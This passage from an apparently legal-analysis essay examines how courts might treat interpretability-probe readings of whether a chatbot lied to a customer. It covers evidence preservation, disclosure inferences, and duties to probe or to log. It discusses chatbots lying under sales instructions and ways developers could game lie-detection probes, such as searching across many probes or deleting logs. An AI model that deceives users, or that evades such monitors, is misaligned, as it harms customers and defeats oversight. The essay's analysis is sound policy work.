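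Suppose the heater chatbot's developer has a monitoring system that deletes its scores after 30 days. If the system deletes the score for the disputed sentence before the developer has any reason to expect a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) does not apply. If the customer complains on day 20 and nobody remembers to switch off the deletion, the developer has probably been negligent. The judge might let the lawyers tell the jury about the lost score, but could not tell the jury to assume that it was "lie". The judge could give that instruction if an engineer saw a "lie" score and deleted it because of the complaint.

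The intent requirement makes some sense as a matter of evidence. An automatic deletion is equally likely whatever the score was, so a court can't infer anything about the score from it. An engineer who deletes a single score, however, probably disliked it. But the requirement leaves the customer worse off when a score is lost innocently, and a developer that wants to get rid of unfavorable scores can try to make the deletion look routine.

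The EU presumption does not require intent, but it addresses a different failure, because it applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence it has. Other parts of Rule 37 let a judge treat the disputed facts as proved when a party defies an order to produce existing records. The Directive does not specify what happens if a developer deletes its logs before anyone asks for them. The logs would arguably no longer be at the developer's disposal, so the customer would have to rely on national law.

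### What a developer must keep for someone to repeat a reading

Retaining a probe score alone would not allow anyone to check it. To repeat a reading, an analyst needs the following:

| What to keep | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint that answered the customer, in the numerical format in which it ran | An updated model produces different activations. |
| The full prompt, including the sales instructions, earlier messages and any documents the chatbot looked up, along with the exact tokens of the answer | Any earlier token can affect the activations for the disputed sentence. |
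| The sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words | The analyst needs them to ask the question again under the same conditions. |
| The software version and type of hardware | Different systems round numbers differently. |
| The probe, with its layer, tokens read, threshold, training data and code | Without them, nobody can recompute the score or look for confounders. |
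| The run log | It shows which other probes someone applied to the sentence. |

The analyst can recompute the original score without the sampling settings by feeding the saved answer back into the model token by token. This produces the same activations however the model originally chose the words. She would need the settings to measure how often the chatbot gives the false answer, with and without the sales instructions.

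Rounding can change a probe's reading, but it rarely does. A computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then adds 0.3 typically gets 0.6000000000000001, but it gets 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. A model performs billions of such operations, and their order can vary with the hardware or the number of customers it is serving at once. If the threshold is 0.7, these small differences could reverse a reading by turning a score of 0.7001 into 0.6999. The parties could agree beforehand to treat scores that close to the threshold as inconclusive.

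Deleting the checkpoint is a more serious risk. Cen and colleagues note that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version that caused the harm. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, the parties have already disputed which logs and other records OpenAI must keep.

### Activations that nobody stored

Developers have a practical reason not to store activations, which take up far more space than text. In a model like Llama 3.3 70B, each of the 80 layers outputs 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 500-token answer take up about 655 megabytes, while the text takes up a few kilobytes. The checkpoint takes up about 140 gigabytes, as much as the activations for roughly 200 such answers. A company that serves thousands of customers would spend far less on storage if it kept only the checkpoint and the conversations.

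Rule 37(e) is limited to stored information, so it is unclear whether activations that existed for a fraction of a second can count as lost under it. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal magistrate judge in California ruled that data held briefly in a web server's working memory was electronically stored information. She ordered the website's operators to start preserving it, but declined to punish them for not having done so earlier. A customer could cite that decision to get future activations saved, but it would be less useful for a conversation that took place before the lawsuit.

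An analyst can recompute activations from the checkpoint and the conversation, which makes the question less important. If the developer still has both, the activations are replaceable and the rule does not apply. If it deleted the checkpoint after the complaint, the customer can argue that the checkpoint is the lost record, which avoids any dispute about working memory. The developer should therefore have to preserve the checkpoint as soon as it expects a lawsuit, even if it never stored any activations.

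A developer cannot lose or disclose a probe reading that nobody took. But if it has kept the model and the conversation and offers no reading, the court has to decide whether to infer anything from that.

### When silence should count against a developer

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, modeled why buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. In their models, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Suppose five sellers have products worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5, and buyers offer any silent seller the average, $3. The sellers with the $4 and $5 products will prove what theirs are worth. The average among the silent sellers then falls to $2, so the $3 seller does the same. The average falls again to $1.50, and the $2 seller follows. Only the $1 seller stays silent, so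 buyers can correctly infer that a silent seller's product is worth $1.

A probe reads either "honest" or "lie". If everyone knows that the developer has a reading and could show it, a developer with an "honest" reading will do so, and others can infer that a silent developer has a "lie" reading. The law professor Gerhard Wagner applied similar reasoning at an April 2026 hearing on Germany's product liability reform. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), he expected the prospect of court-ordered disclosure to encourage defendants to discourage hopeless lawsuits by revealing evidence early.

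The argument weakens if the silent party might have no evidence. In a 1985 model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, investors don't know whether a company's manager has received any information, and a manager who has received none can't prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from managers with no news.

Suppose a judge starts at even odds between a lie and an honest error. The developer probes the disputed sentence with probability q, the reading is perfectly accurate, and the developer shows it only if it is "honest". If the chatbot lied, the developer is always silent. If the chatbot made an honest error, the developer is silent only when it did not probe, which has probability 1 − q. After silence, the probability of honest error is therefore

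(1 − q) / (2 − q)

The table also gives the figures for one run of the 90/10 probe used earlier.

| Probability that the developer probed | Honest error after silence, perfect reading | Honest error after silence, 90/10 probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 17% | 23% |
| 20% | 44% | 46% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Other evidence can outweigh a developer's silence. If chat logs put the probability of honest error at 70%, silence about a perfect reading would bring it below 50% only if the judge thought it more than 57% likely that the developer had probed the model. That seems plausible for a large AI company with its own interpretability researchers, but not for a shop that runs an open-weight model on its own server.

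The calculation assumes that the developer's decision to probe does not depend on the truth, but developers that expect a good reading may probe more often. If the probe is perfectly accurate, only the probing rate among developers whose chatbots made honest errors affects the calculation, because the others stay silent whether they probe or not. If innocent developers usually probe, silence is more suspicious.

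A developer that can search through many probes will usually find an "honest" reading to show, so it will rarely need to stay silent. The court should therefore focus on the run log. If the developer offers one reading but refuses to produce a log it is known to have, the court can reasonably infer that the log would show a search.

### A duty to probe or a duty to log

Suppose there are 200 disputes, half about lies and half about honest errors, and developers probe 20% of the time with perfect accuracy. Twenty of the developers with honest errors show their readings and win. The other 80 did not run a probe, which no law required, so a judge cannot distinguish them from the 100 whose chatbots lied. A judge who follows the probabilities rules against all 180 silent developers and is wrong about 80 of them.

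A duty to probe would solve this problem if probes were perfect, because all 100 developers with honest errors would have a reading to show. With the 90/10 probe, courts that relied on the readings would decide 180 of the 200 disputes correctly. But they would decide only about 104 correctly, barely better than chance, at the accuracy Cooney and colleagues measured for the weaker of their two probes on models trained to lie. The duty would also burden small companies that have no one who can run a probe. And unless the law prescribed a protocol, a developer could comply by choosing a probe that classifies obedience as honesty.

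A duty to log would require a developer to record any probing it chose to do. In the example, the 80 developers that made honest errors and never probed could produce empty logs, and the court would have no reason to penalize them. Of the 100 developers whose chatbots lied, 20 would have a "lie" reading on record and would have to disclose it or refuse to produce the log. The other 80 would also have empty logs, so 160 disputes would depend on other evidence. The duty would uncover fewer lies than mandatory probing with a perfect probe, but it would protect developers that have nothing to hide. It would also add little burden, because a score and its settings take up very little space.

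An empty log is good evidence only if the developer could not have probed the sentence elsewhere, such as on a private copy of the activations. The duty could also encourage developers to avoid probing, since an empty log would be safe. The Directive already limits this incentive. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a developer that never probed would have trouble using this defense if a published probe would have revealed the problem. Countries may also withhold the defense, as Finland's draft does, according to Jones Day.

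The EU could add a logging duty without creating a new penalty. If product safety law required developers to log probe runs on deployed models to prevent harm from false safety claims, a developer that kept no log would violate a mandatory requirement. Article 10 would then let the court presume a defect, though the developer could rebut the presumption.

Until a law requires developers to keep logs, courts should be careful about penalizing a developer for not having one. A penalty would be easier to justify if the developer kept a log and deleted it after a complaint, or if it logs all its other safety tests but has no record for the disputed conversation.
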